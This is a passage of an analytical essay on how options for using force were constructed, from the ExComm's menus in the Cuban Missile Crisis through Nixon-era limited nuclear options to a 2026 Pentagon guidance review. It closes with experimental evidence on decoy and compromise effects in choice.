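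On 15 October, the day before Kennedy heard about the missiles, McNamara and the Chiefs discussed how long an invasion would take to prepare. One plan, OPLAN 314, needed 18 days, according to the State Department's notes for that meeting. McNamara objected that the United States could not announce an action and then do nothing during a long build-up, as Britain and France had done over Suez. Another plan, OPLAN 316, called for an airborne assault after five days, but some of the Marines it needed were in California, an 18-day voyage away. McNamara thought military action was very unlikely in the next 30 days.

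Preparations for a blockade were further along. On 1 October, after a briefing on signs that offensive missiles had reached Cuba, McNamara and the Chiefs had told the Atlantic commander to be ready to impose one. The commander ordered the preparations two days later and used a scheduled amphibious exercise as cover.

### The first list

Secretary of State Dean Rusk spoke first about what to do. In the transcript of the morning meeting published by the JFK Library, he offered two broad alternatives. One was a quick strike, and the other was to warn allies and Khrushchev, bring in the Organization of American States and tell Castro privately that Moscow was using him.

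McNamara then said that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, and had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear storage sites as well as the missiles. He estimated that such a strike would kill two or three thousand Cubans. Taylor wanted to add a naval blockade, but only to stop more weapons from arriving once the strike had begun.

President Kennedy turned the discussion into a numbered list. The first option was a strike on the three known missile bases, the second a wider strike, and the third both strikes with a blockade. The fourth item was how far to consult allies. Robert Kennedy added a fifth, an invasion. By the end of the meeting the president had cut the list to three options, all attacks, and said that "we're certainly going to do number one". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had to ask whether he had decided against a political approach,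 and said somebody should prepare one.

Kennedy himself, not a general, dropped diplomacy from the list of options while summing up, so he was briefly writing the options as well as choosing among them.

The group met again at 6.30 that evening. According to Naftali and Zelikow, who edited the transcript *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, McNamara and his deputy had spent their last 40 minutes at the Pentagon outlining three courses of action. The first was political, and McNamara thought it would probably fail. The second, which he said lay between the other two, was to watch Cuba openly, blockade further offensive weapons and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba moved against the United States. The third was some form of attack on Cuba. A blockade had become an alternative to bombing within seven hours of the start of the first meeting.

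A middle option benefits from the compromise effect, and Kennedy eventually chose the middle one. But McNamara did little to promote it that evening and told the group it had "some major defects".

Nobody listed the option of leaving the missiles alone, although McNamara's analysis pointed towards it. When Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance, McNamara replied that the Chiefs thought "substantially" and that he thought not at all. Kennedy's reason for acting was political. He had publicly warned against such missiles in September, and he told the group, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." His warning had ruled out accepting the missiles a month before the group drew up its options.

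### How large was a limited strike?

Kennedy kept asking about a strike on the missiles alone. McNamara first told him it would need relatively few sorties (flights by one aircraft), then several hundred, and later that evening at least 50 to 100. He could not be more exact because nobody had planned such a strike. He said the Pentagon ought to provide the option since the president had shown an interest, and that doing so would be easy. The Joint Staff worked through the night and produced estimates for five sizes of attack, which appear in the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*.

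| Option | Targets | Estimated sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medium-range missiles and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | Also MiG fighters and Il-28 bombers | 104 |
| III | Also other air forces, anti-aircraft missiles, surface-to-surface missiles and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All significant military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | The same, with tanks | 2,002 |

These figures did not explicitly include fighter escorts, attacks on air defences along the route or flights to photograph the damage. When planners added them several days later, the totals rose substantially. Taylor was dismayed because the White House already had the lower numbers, and "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," he told the Chiefs.

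On 20 October McNamara said the Chiefs' planned strike involved 800 sorties. The next day General Walter Sweeney, who would command the attack, told Kennedy that he needed another 150 aircraft to hit the missiles and 500 for the whole job. These figures are hard to compare because some are for flights and others for aircraft, and because photographs kept revealing more missile sites. Not every estimate rose. On the first evening McNamara had described the wide attack as 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days, or 3,500 to 5,000 in all, which is more than Option V. The estimates grew most clearly for the smaller strikes, where supporting flights made up a larger share of the work.

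The Chiefs disliked the smallest strike, against the missiles alone, for military reasons: it would leave Cuban aircraft free to hit Florida and use up the advantage of surprise. On 16 October they agreed to recommend doing nothing if that strike was the choice. They also had an institutional reason to object. The next day they decided to put their opposition on record, because they might otherwise get the blame if things went wrong.

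The option of striking only the missiles was dropped from the menu, restored and dropped again within four days. On 18 October Taylor asked Kennedy to discard this partial strike, and afterwards told the Chiefs that the meeting had agreed on Option III, IV or V. On 20 October Kennedy ordered that strike plans include only missiles and missile sites. On 21 October, according to the State Department's notes, he told Taylor and Sweeney that if he did attack, they would do the whole job.

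The forecasts of success also varied. McNamara told Kennedy that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, while General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told the Chiefs it would destroy 90 per cent of the known targets. Both could have been right if the photographs had found only about three-quarters of the missiles, since 90 per cent of three-quarters is about two-thirds. Intelligence officers reported 16 operational missiles on 20 October. Destroying two-thirds of them would leave about five able to fire, compared with one or two at LeMay's rate.

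### From five courses to two drafts

On the evening of 17 October the advisers discussed five courses of action, which Taylor described to the Chiefs the next morning. Course A was to inform some allied leaders and then hit only the missile sites, and Rusk rejected it. Course B would have given Khrushchev about three days' notice before the strike, and the Pentagon rejected that. Course C combined a complete blockade with a declaration of war. Course D was a strike on nearly all military targets after brief political steps, and Course E was the same strike without them. Nobody supported E, but the Chiefs decided E plus a complete blockade was the least they could accept.

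Photographs of more permanent missile sites then made several people more warlike. Taylor, who had opposed an invasion on the first evening, now favoured one, and he reported that McNamara said the new intelligence made an invasion necessary. Taylor told the Chiefs on the afternoon of 18 October that relying on maximum political effort alone was "out". But by that evening Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade combined with political action, according to the State Department's notes for 19 October.

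The options were drawn up in a less orderly way than the lettered list suggests. The State Department's index of documents for October 1962 includes separate papers on a limited strike, a blockade and an invasion. But when Rusk opened the meeting of 19 October by asking a deputy to present a programme, the deputy was not ready, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The advisers then split into two teams, one to argue for a blockade and the other for an attack.

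The Pentagon also assigned teams to the options on 20 October, and oddly put some men to work on options they did not favour. Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, led the blockade team while protesting that a blockade meant locking the barn door after the horse was gone, according to the State Department's notes for that day. McNamara, who favoured the blockade, sat on the team that reviewed a surprise attack. Opponents who draft an option may expose its real weaknesses, but they can also make it look worse than it is.

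That afternoon Kennedy read a draft for each option. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and counsel, had written the blockade version, and Bundy handed him the air strike version. In the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council*, McNamara lists three disadvantages of a blockade: it would be slow, it would cause political trouble at home and it might make the United States look weak. He also lists four advantages, including that it would upset allies least and avoid a sudden attack that might provoke a Soviet response.

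By this point each of the serious options was a sequence of steps. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and CIA Director John McCone wanted a blockade, then an air strike 72 hours later if the missiles stayed. McNamara wanted a blockade followed by negotiation. Kennedy approved the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike, partly because he expected to know within a day or two whether work on the missiles had stopped. Bombing first would have left much less to negotiate about. A blockade let him bomb later, although he would lose surprise and more missiles would be ready.

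Advisers agreed on 17 October that a blockade required a declaration of war. Rusk came to prefer the word "quarantine", and officials adopted it on 21 October, partly because it let them escalate to a "blockade" later. Kennedy announced the quarantine on television on 22 October.

### The missile trade

The United States had 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. On the morning of 16 October, the first day of the crisis, Kennedy asked how many there were. That evening he compared Khrushchev's move to the United States suddenly putting a large number of such missiles in Turkey, which he said would be dangerous. "Well, we did, Mr. President," Bundy replied. Nobody proposed trading the Jupiters for the Soviet missiles in Cuba that day, even though both had been discussed.

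Four days later, the trade had become a concession to hold in reserve. McNamara told the meeting of 20 October that to get the missiles out of Cuba by negotiation, the United States would probably have to withdraw its own from Turkey and Italy, and perhaps accept a time limit on its use of the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to immediately offer to withdraw from Turkey and Guantánamo. Kennedy sharply refused to give up the base. He was willing to discuss the US missiles, but only later and only if the Soviet side raised them.

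On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long private letter suggesting that Soviet military specialists would not need to stay in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. His second letter, on 27 October, also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The ExComm decided to accept the first letter and ignore the second, as Welch and Blight recount in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1987). That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba, hinted at military action if the Soviet missiles stayed, and privately assured Dobrynin that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey. Khrushchev accepted the US terms the next morning.

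The full ExComm had not supported that assurance, according to Cohn. On 27 October, Kennedy also had an option that was not on the menu his advisers were debating. Rusk had asked Andrew Cordier, a former UN official at Columbia University, to be ready to suggest that U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. As far as Rusk knew, only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew about the plan, and they never used it.

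The Soviet side proposed the public half of the bargain, a US promise not to invade Cuba. Philip Brenner, in another chapter of Nathan's book, finds no evidence that the ExComm considered offering Cuba such a pledge to defuse the crisis. Rusk came close on 20 October, when he suggested sending a UN group to reassure people who feared a US invasion. US officials were trying to bring Castro down, so they were unlikely to think first of promising not to invade. At the end of the first evening's meeting, Bundy asked Kennedy to approve a list of sabotage operations in Cuba.

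### Four explanations of the menu

Graham Allison's account of how organisations shaped the choice is the best known. He set it out in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and expanded it in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In his organisational model, a government is a set of large bodies that act by routine, so leaders mostly choose among things those bodies have already prepared. In Allison's account, civilians wanted a small "surgical" strike, while the Air Force worked from existing plans for a much larger one. Those plans defined the "air strike" option, which helped push Kennedy towards the blockade.

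Later evidence supports part of Allison's account. On the morning of 16 October, before Kennedy's first meeting, the Chiefs had already agreed to attack airfields, anti-aircraft missiles, patrol boats and tanks along with the missiles, and McNamara said at the meeting that any strike would have to include much of that list. But OPLAN 312 allowed for strikes on single targets, and the Joint Staff needed only a night to prepare an estimate for a strike on the missiles alone, so the lack of a ready plan was a smaller obstacle than Allison suggests. The Chiefs argued openly against the smaller strike.

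Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argue that Allison's assumptions are often unclear, that many of his hypotheses do not follow from them, and that several propositions in the organisational model are logically wrong. One ambiguity concerns why organisations offer short lists of options. Allison says they do so partly because alternatives take resources to produce, but also because they want to control the choice, for instance by "serving up one real alternative framed by two extremes". Only the second explanation requires a conflict with the president's goals. Bendor and Hammond think the case where everyone shares those goals deserves separate study, because people who want the same thing can still fail to pass on what each of them knows.

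More staff or more time could fix a list of options that is short because planning takes a lot of work, but neither would help much if the person writing it is trying to steer the decision. Both causes were present in October 1962. Nobody had planned the missiles-only strike until Kennedy asked for it, and once the plan existed, the Chiefs tried to have it dropped.

Bendor and Hammond also find Allison's model of a rational government too simple. It covers a single moment and largely ignores uncertainty and the other side's replies. Under that model, a blockade looks weak because it leaves the missiles in place, but it looks much better to a leader who expects to learn from the first move and then choose again.

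Paul Anderson argued in a 1983 article, *Decision Making by Objection and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that the group took up one proposal at a time, raised objections and then accepted or dropped it, rather than comparing options. The discussion of Courses A to E fits this account well, since Rusk ruled out one and the Pentagon another. So does the first evening, when Robert Kennedy suggested announcing the discovery while aircraft circled over the missiles, and Taylor answered that the crews would hide the missiles. The meeting of 20 October fits less well, because President Kennedy had two written routes in front of him and heard the advantages and disadvantages of the blockade. Cohn adds that Anderson relied only on the ExComm's minutes, which could not show what the president decided outside its meetings.

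A group that decides by objection tends to keep the option that draws the fewest objections, which may not be the best one available. The outcome also depends heavily on the order in which people make proposals, because nobody can object to an option before someone proposes it.

Cohn goes further and doubts that the ExComm made the decision. In her view, Kennedy may have leaned towards a blockade before the group first met, the Navy's preparations made one feasible, and the group's main job was to build agreement around a choice he had already made. He told Robert Kennedy and Sorensen to unite the group behind the blockade while the others were still debating it. He had his brother ask members for written recommendations, but when they brought them on 21 October, he declined to collect them.

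Her evidence is good for the last few days and weaker for the beginning. She dates the instruction to pull the group together to 18 October in one place and 19 October in another. Sorensen's account puts it just after Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs, which makes the 19th more likely. The debate therefore probably continued for about a day after Kennedy made up his mind, not the three or more she claims. She also reads his remark on 16 October that submarines could get past a blockade as a sign that he was already working out the details. In the transcript it sounds more like an objection, and later in the same meeting he said he was certain to bomb the missiles. According to an official history that Cohn quotes, the existing blockade plans were not designed for this situation. They gave Kennedy ships in roughly the right place, but McNamara supplied the idea of using a blockade instead of an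 attack.

### Did more days and more advisers help?

The usual lesson of the crisis is that Kennedy chose well because he had time and a range of advice, which is partly true. If he had been forced to decide by lunchtime on 16 October, he would probably have bombed the missile sites, as he said himself. The extra days let his advisers ask what would happen after an attack, a question McNamara said that evening they had not properly considered.

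The blockade emerged as a separate option in less than a day, and much of the following week was spent gathering support for it. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson, who attended some of the sessions, found them "repetitive, leaderless, and a waste of time". He favoured an air strike and lost the argument, though the tapes confirm that the discussions were repetitive. Delay also made some options worse. McNamara had said on the first morning that he would oppose a strike once the missiles were operational, and 16 of them were by 20 October. New photographs led Taylor to favour an invasion. The extra time therefore allowed the options to be examined more thoroughly, but the situation became more dangerous in the meantime.

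The number of advisers had mixed effects as well. McNamara's blockade proposal and Bundy's question about a political approach widened the range of options, but Kennedy would have consulted both men anyway. A larger group also gave the Chiefs more chances to eliminate the smallest strike option. On 27 October Kennedy kept the most sensitive concession from most of his advisers, probably because a wider debate would have made a leak or a veto more likely.

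Kennedy's own questions had a clearer effect. The missiles-only strike got onto paper because he kept asking about it, and it stayed under discussion for days because he told Taylor not to let the Chiefs "knock us out on this one". He was less curious about diplomacy on the first day, and that part of the list stayed thin, since a leader's questions widen a menu only on the subjects the leader thinks to ask about.

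Some of the greatest dangers came from events that no adviser had listed. After Kennedy's speech, US nuclear forces went to the alert level just below full war footing. General Power, who had overseen the drafting of SIOP-62, sent the order uncoded, so Soviet listeners could read it, and McNamara found out only in 1987, according to Welch and Blight. On 27 October, one U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and a Soviet-made missile shot down another over Cuba. Either incident could have started the fighting that the advisers had spent eleven days trying to control.

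Luck also helped decide how many days the advisers had. U-2 flights took no photographs of Cuba between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials did not want to provoke fire from the new anti-aircraft sites. On the first evening, the CIA estimated that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks. If the clouds had lasted another two weeks, McNamara's rule against striking operational missiles would have excluded an air strike before the advisers first met.

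## Limited nuclear options from 1969 to the 2026 strategy review

On 27 January 1969, a week after taking office, Richard Nixon heard a briefing at the Pentagon on the nuclear war plan, SIOP-4. It updated the plan that Kennedy's officials had reshaped in 1961 and 1962, and it still offered five main attacks. The briefing startled Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) recounts from declassified documents that the two men thought the attacks were useless for a crisis in Europe, the Middle East or Asia, and that nobody would believe a threat to launch one.

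Kissinger spent the next five years asking for smaller nuclear options. Officials came to call these limited nuclear options, meaning planned strikes much smaller than a general attack and intended to end a war or control its escalation.

### The menu Nixon inherited

The three tasks of the 1961 guidance had become ALPHA (nuclear forces outside cities), BRAVO (conventional forces outside cities) and CHARLIE (nuclear forces inside cities and 70 per cent of urban industry). ALPHA now also covered the main military and political control centres. Burr gives approximate figures for 1971.

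| Attack | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest attack used nearly as many weapons as the whole of SIOP-62. The options differed much more in their targets than in the number of weapons. In a pre-emptive attack, leaving out CHARLIE removed two-thirds of the installations but only a sixth of the weapons. A president could also exempt whole countries, but a full attack on China took about 600 weapons, so sparing it would have left about 3,600 for the other countries. The 1971 list omits the 1962 plan's option to answer a Soviet attack by striking only nuclear forces, an option Lemnitzer had doubted anyone would use.

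The smaller attacks also could not achieve their purpose of destroying Soviet nuclear forces. A National Security Council committee concluded in January 1972 that US forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability". If a president had chosen ALPHA, the United States would have fired 3,200 weapons and the Soviet Union would still have been able to destroy American cities.

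Nixon seems to have disliked the death estimates as much as the strategy. In May 1969 he took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post, probably a rehearsal of the SIOP options. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon asked many questions about the "kill results" and evidently worried about the "lightly tossed about millions of deaths".

### Why the requests produced so little

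Kissinger raised the idea of "smaller packages" at a National Security Council meeting in February 1969. In July he told Nixon that he wanted more discriminating options than the SIOP, and sent the Pentagon a request for a study. The Joint Chiefs had already reported that year that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changes would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the defense secretary's covering memo for that report.

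The Pentagon's answer to the July request remains classified, but a later history by the Institute for Defense Analyses summarised it. The Pentagon's study found that the United States had a "good capability" to carry out a preplanned attack, but that its command centres could not support a limited nuclear war. Neither the centre at the Pentagon nor its alternate in Maryland could survive an attack, and the airborne post could do only part of their work. This was a better objection than the Chiefs', because a massive attack needs a single order, whereas a leader who fires a few weapons and waits for the reply must still be alive, informed and in contact with the forces afterwards.

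In March 1970 Kissinger flew to SAC headquarters to learn more about the SIOP. General Bruce Holloway, who ran both SAC and the targeting staff, reported that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had deliberately not gone into certain aspects of the plan. Kissinger was trying to give the president more options, but the people who wrote the existing ones had decided how much of the plan to show him. Kissinger was less impressed than Holloway thought. In a telephone call that day he seems to have complained about "limited options" that involved an "enormous number of missiles".

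Military resistance explains only part of the delay. In July 1969 Kissinger asked, among other things, how well US forces could deter and respond to "less than all-out" Soviet attacks. An analyst could answer that without drafting a single strike, and the request did not mention the SIOP or discriminating options. In February 1970 Nixon publicly questioned whether a president should have only the option of mass destruction. But when Kissinger criticized the "horror strategy" at a meeting that July, Nixon showed little interest in ordering a study of it. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird commissioned one a few weeks later, and the Joint Chiefs took until the following April to finish it.

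In 1973 General John Meyer, Holloway's successor, told a visitor from the arms control agency that designing limited options would require a presidential directive. Kennedy's officials had issued guidance in October 1961 and had five new options within a year. Kissinger, by contrast, mostly asked for studies and received them.

### From the Foster panel to NSDM-242

The work that finally changed the plan began in early 1972, when Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, to lead a panel on whether the nuclear plans could adapt to a crisis. By July the panel had sorted possible attacks into limited, selective and major options, the last of which were essentially the existing SIOP attacks. Philip Odeen, who summarised the report for Kissinger, thought a limited option might end a war quickly and with little destruction. If it failed, the panel wanted US forces to reduce the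 enemy's remaining military power and ability to recover, as well as destroy people and industry.

While the panel was working, Kissinger told a committee that there was a "risk of our being paralyzed in a crisis" because the United States had no options short of an all-out response. James Schlesinger, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that limited strikes would need missiles accurate enough to destroy well-protected nuclear targets. Burr says this was the idea behind the M-X missile of the 1980s. The request for smaller plans had become partly an argument for new weapons. The United States already had nearly 13,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas, in Europe, in Asia and at sea, so the problem Kissinger described was mainly a lack of plans.

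Odeen told Kissinger in January 1973 that the Pentagon panel's report lacked detail on the limited and regional options Kissinger had been requesting since 1969. Odeen still wanted to act on the report because he thought nuclear policy had been outside the president's control for too long. In February Kissinger ordered a government-wide review, National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM-169). Odeen had recommended that the National Security Council staff chair it, but Foster, who had led the Pentagon panel, chaired it instead. The review raised the question of whether anyone could control escalation after nuclear use, but on the whole it judged the new strategy "desirable and feasible".

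When officials met on 9 August 1973, Kissinger called it "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people. He wanted a president to be able to absorb the options before a crisis, and he told the Chiefs to start planning as if Nixon had already signed the order. The director of the Joint Staff warned that the work could take up to two years.

Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on 17 January 1974. It directed planners to prepare a wide range of limited options that would show an adversary both that the situation was serious and that the United States wanted to exercise restraint. Kissinger's covering memo redescribed the largest attacks, changing their goal from the "wholesale destruction" of Soviet forces, people and industry to "systematic attacks" on military, economic and political structures. Burr observes that if there was a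 real difference between destroying people and destroying those structures, Kissinger did not explain it. The new wording made the largest attacks sound milder without showing that they would kill fewer people.

### What made an option limited

Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, approved detailed guidance in April 1974. It called for major attack options, selected attack options, regional nuclear options and limited nuclear options. It set measurable goals for the major options, such as moderate damage to about 70 per cent of the facilities that supported the enemy's war economy. It discussed limited options only in general terms, which Burr suggests may reflect how hard it was to invent plausible ones.

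Public descriptions of these options therefore explain their purpose much more clearly than their contents. Burr's account includes no target list for a limited strike, and the government still withholds most details of the SIOP. The best clue to how large a strike officers had in mind is Meyer's doubt that the Soviet leadership would see any attack of more than a few missiles as limited, particularly in a crisis.

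But the guidance's damage standards favoured larger strikes. They could require a 90 per cent expectation of damage, or more for some attacks. As with SIOP-62, such a standard often meant two or more weapons for each target, so a limited strike on ten targets could need 20 weapons. The guidance may not have held limited options to that standard, but a planner who applied it out of habit could have doubled the size of the attack the enemy saw.

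The next version of the plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing. Reaching a decision took about five of those years and the planning took two, much as the director of the Joint Staff had predicted. Burr calls the Pentagon's effort to supply the options "not altogether successful", and his later chapter on Kissinger's search is titled *Is This the Best They Can Do?* By the end of the decade, the Carter administration had written new guidance that put less emphasis on the complicated task of destroying the enemy's capacity for economic recovery.

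After the Cold War, STRATCOM relied more on adaptive planning. During the 1990s it developed the ability to quickly produce strikes against smaller hostile states, but a former Pentagon official told the *Washington Post* in 2002 that no such target packages had been prepared in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Guidance Led to New Nuclear Strike Plans Against Proliferators*, a revision of the national war plan then added executable regional options, so strikes that planners had expected to write during a crisis were now planned beforehand.

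### The 2026 strategy review

On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of war for policy, told a STRATCOM conference in Omaha that the Pentagon wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". He said he feared a regional war with local nuclear use more than a surprise mass attack on the United States. In such a war, one side might mistake a military move for the start of a total attack and respond on a much larger scale. "It's not taking away options for the president. It's adding credible options," he said, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*.

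Colby described the work as a review of employment guidance, not another nuclear posture review. He announced no change of policy and said the Pentagon would not publish the result. Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM, told reporters the same day that the aim was "expanding options" and giving the president room to decide in any escalation scenario. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports these remarks and treats Colby's speech as the announcement of the review, but Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) dates the first announcement to March.

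NBC News reported that the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to destroy enough of an enemy's nuclear forces to prevent effective retaliation. That can be consistent with Colby's promise to take nothing away. Planners could keep the large attacks on the list but assign them fewer weapons or less effort, which would change the options even if their names stayed the same.

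Colby's statement on increasing the president's options, which Klippenstein published, was for a closed Senate briefing in September. On 24 November, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to abandon the plans. Their letter called tactical nuclear weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*).

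The public still does not know how many options the Pentagon wants to add, how large they would be or what they would hit. Liang expects the change to involve buying more types of tactical weapon, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would authorise new air- and ground-launched ones. Neither Colby nor Correll said whether the United States would add strategic warheads in response to China's build-up. They also left unclear whether the new options are for responding to an enemy's nuclear use or for first use. Correll put deterrence first, but Liang notes that a 2022 report co-written by Colby recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. The executive branch must send Congress a summary of changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect, but the law as Liang describes it does not require public disclosure.

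### Would more options make nuclear use more likely?

The case for limited options has changed little since 1969, and it has four steps:

1. The crises a president is likely to face involve interests short of national survival.
2. A president with only massive options would refuse to use any of them.
3. An adversary would expect that refusal and might attack because of it.
4. A small strike, or the threat of one, could stop a war before it became a general one.

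Few critics dispute the claim about likely crises. Air Force General Richard Yudkin made it in 1969, arguing that smaller strikes would make US commitments to other countries more believable. Colby makes it about regional wars with China or Russia. But the claim also weakens the hope of stopping a war with a small strike. In a May 2026 speech, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Colby (2026) warned that US strategy cannot assume that the balance of resolve favours the United States, and that the opposite may be true, especially close to an adversary's territory. If the enemy cares more about the outcome, using a few nuclear weapons might bring a larger reply instead of a settlement.

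Kissinger's fear of paralysis was reasonable when the smallest planned attack used 3,200 weapons, but it is less convincing now. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) points out that the United States already has the B61-12 bomb and the low-yield W76-2 warhead on submarine missiles, with an adjustable-yield cruise missile due soon. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that STRATCOM can also plan a small strike fairly quickly. Breaking Defense's summary of the worry, that a president might have to choose between no response and "world-ending force", therefore leaves out many of the options now available. Supporters can answer that a weapon is useful only if it is in the right region and can reach its target, which is roughly why Correll wants a "diversity" of launchers.

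Refusing to launch may also be the right decision. Colby sees it as a drawback of the large options that political leaders would probably decline to use them. A critic would say the system is working as it should when a leader declines, provided the leader has conventional and diplomatic choices.

It is harder to judge whether a poor menu invites attack. Kissinger said his nightmare was that "someone might decide to take a run at us". In 1969 a senior CIA official, R. Jack Smith, had told him that a limited Soviet nuclear attack on the United States was the "least likely contingency". No such attack came in the seven years before SIOP-5, but this is weak evidence against Kissinger because US conventional forces and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were also deterring the Soviet Union. State Department planners worried in December 1973 that the new strategy might harm deterrence, presumably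 because an enemy who expects a small reply has less to fear. Correll holds the opposite view, that more launchers in a region would make an adversary less willing to consider using nuclear weapons there.

The disagreement is sharpest over escalation. Kissinger thought Soviet leaders "will be looking for excuses not to escalate". Yudkin accepted that the first nuclear use would increase the pressure for an all-out attack, but expected resistance to such an attack to outweigh that pressure on both sides. William Colby, the director of central intelligence and grandfather of the present undersecretary, replied to Kissinger that the Soviet Union could escalate through misunderstanding or misreading the signs. His agency's study of August 1974 partly supported both views. It expected the Soviet Union to develop some capacity for limited nuclear operations, for example in Europe or against China,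 but thought it less likely to apply the idea to intercontinental strikes.

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a limited nuclear war, so whether one would stay limited remains unsettled after fifty years of further argument. The Arms Control Association holds that even the smallest nuclear use is not guaranteed to stay small. Colby says only that the options should "stand the chance" of managing escalation favourably.

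Some supporters of limited options think Colby's version is incomplete. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains, advocates of a larger arsenal argue that a threat of small strikes is believable only if the United States would also win at every higher level, since the enemy could otherwise escalate. Colby told the Omaha audience that because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". *The Incompleteness Theorem*, a reply to him, says many earlier strategists concluded that limited options were necessary but not sufficient. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, would welcome an end to damage limitation, because an enemy that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them early.

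The remaining objection is that the menu itself can make a strike look acceptable, as when an option with five weapons appears beside one with 3,000. Markey and Merkley warn that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable". This is partly what supporters intend, since Colby wants strikes that a president could "plausibly authorize". Supporters argue that a believable threat prevents the crisis in which anyone would have to carry it out.

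A small calculation shows what each side has to assume. Let *p* be the chance that a crisis reaches the point where the president considers nuclear use, *u* the chance that the president then orders it, and *g* the chance that it becomes a general nuclear war. Then:

chance of US nuclear use = *p* × *u*

chance of general war by this route = *p* × *u* × *g*

All the percentages below are invented.

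| | Massive options only | Small options added |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis reaches that point (*p*) | 10% | 5% |
| President orders nuclear use (*u*) | 5% | 40% |
| Use becomes general war (*g*) | 100% | 25% |
| US nuclear use | 0.5% | 2% |
| General war | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In this example, the small options prevent half the crises, but nuclear use becomes four times as likely and general war no less likely. If escalation were easier to control, with *g* at 10 per cent, the chance of general war would fall to 0.2 per cent. If the small options prevented no crises and *g* stayed at 25 per cent, the chance would double from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that an enemy uses nuclear weapons first and the harm done by abandoning an ally. Supporters of the small options would give both considerable weight.

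Adding an option to a menu can reduce the loss from omission and can never increase it, because the best action on the longer list is at least as good as before. Critics are concerned about the second loss a menu can cause, which comes from a leader choosing badly among the options listed. The seriousness of that loss depends on what appears alongside the small strike, which looks moderate next to a general attack but drastic next to a blockade. Correll described a range that runs from non-kinetic measures through conventional force to a limited nuclear exchange and then "high-end escalation". If a menu followed that order, limited nuclear use would sit between conventional war and catastrophe, where the compromise effect could make it more attractive.

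## Evidence that the make-up of a list changes choices about force

Critics of limited nuclear options fear that a small strike looks acceptable when listed beside a huge one. Researchers can partly test this by giving similar people different lists and comparing what they choose.

### Decoys and compromises in the laboratory

The decoy effect has a strict definition, which writing about nuclear options often ignores. Suppose a leader is choosing between strikes on missile launchers, with these invented figures:

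| Strike | Launchers destroyed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50,000 |
| B | 60% | 10,000 |
| C | 55% | 15,000 |

Strike C is worse than B on both counts, but it kills fewer people than A. Nobody who cares about these two things should prefer C to B, so adding C should not win B any supporters. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave students choices with this structure among cars, beers, restaurants and other goods. Adding an option like C drew people towards the option like B. This broke a rule of standard models of choice, that a new option can never increase the share of people who pick an existing one.

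Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that products gained buyers once a new item put them in the middle of the range, which is known as the compromise effect. He also found that decoys tended to work better on people who expected to justify their choice to others, as a president would have to.

Later attempts to repeat the decoy result have been less successful. Yang and Lynn reported in 2014 that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. In the same year, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that decoys work mainly when numbers describe every feature, and usually fail when people see a photograph or taste the product. A list of strikes with warhead counts, damage percentages and estimated deaths is much closer to the numerical case. A decoy effect is therefore more plausible when leaders choose from a war plan than when shoppers choose from a supermarket shelf, but it still needs to be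 tested on choices between strikes.

### The Iran scenario

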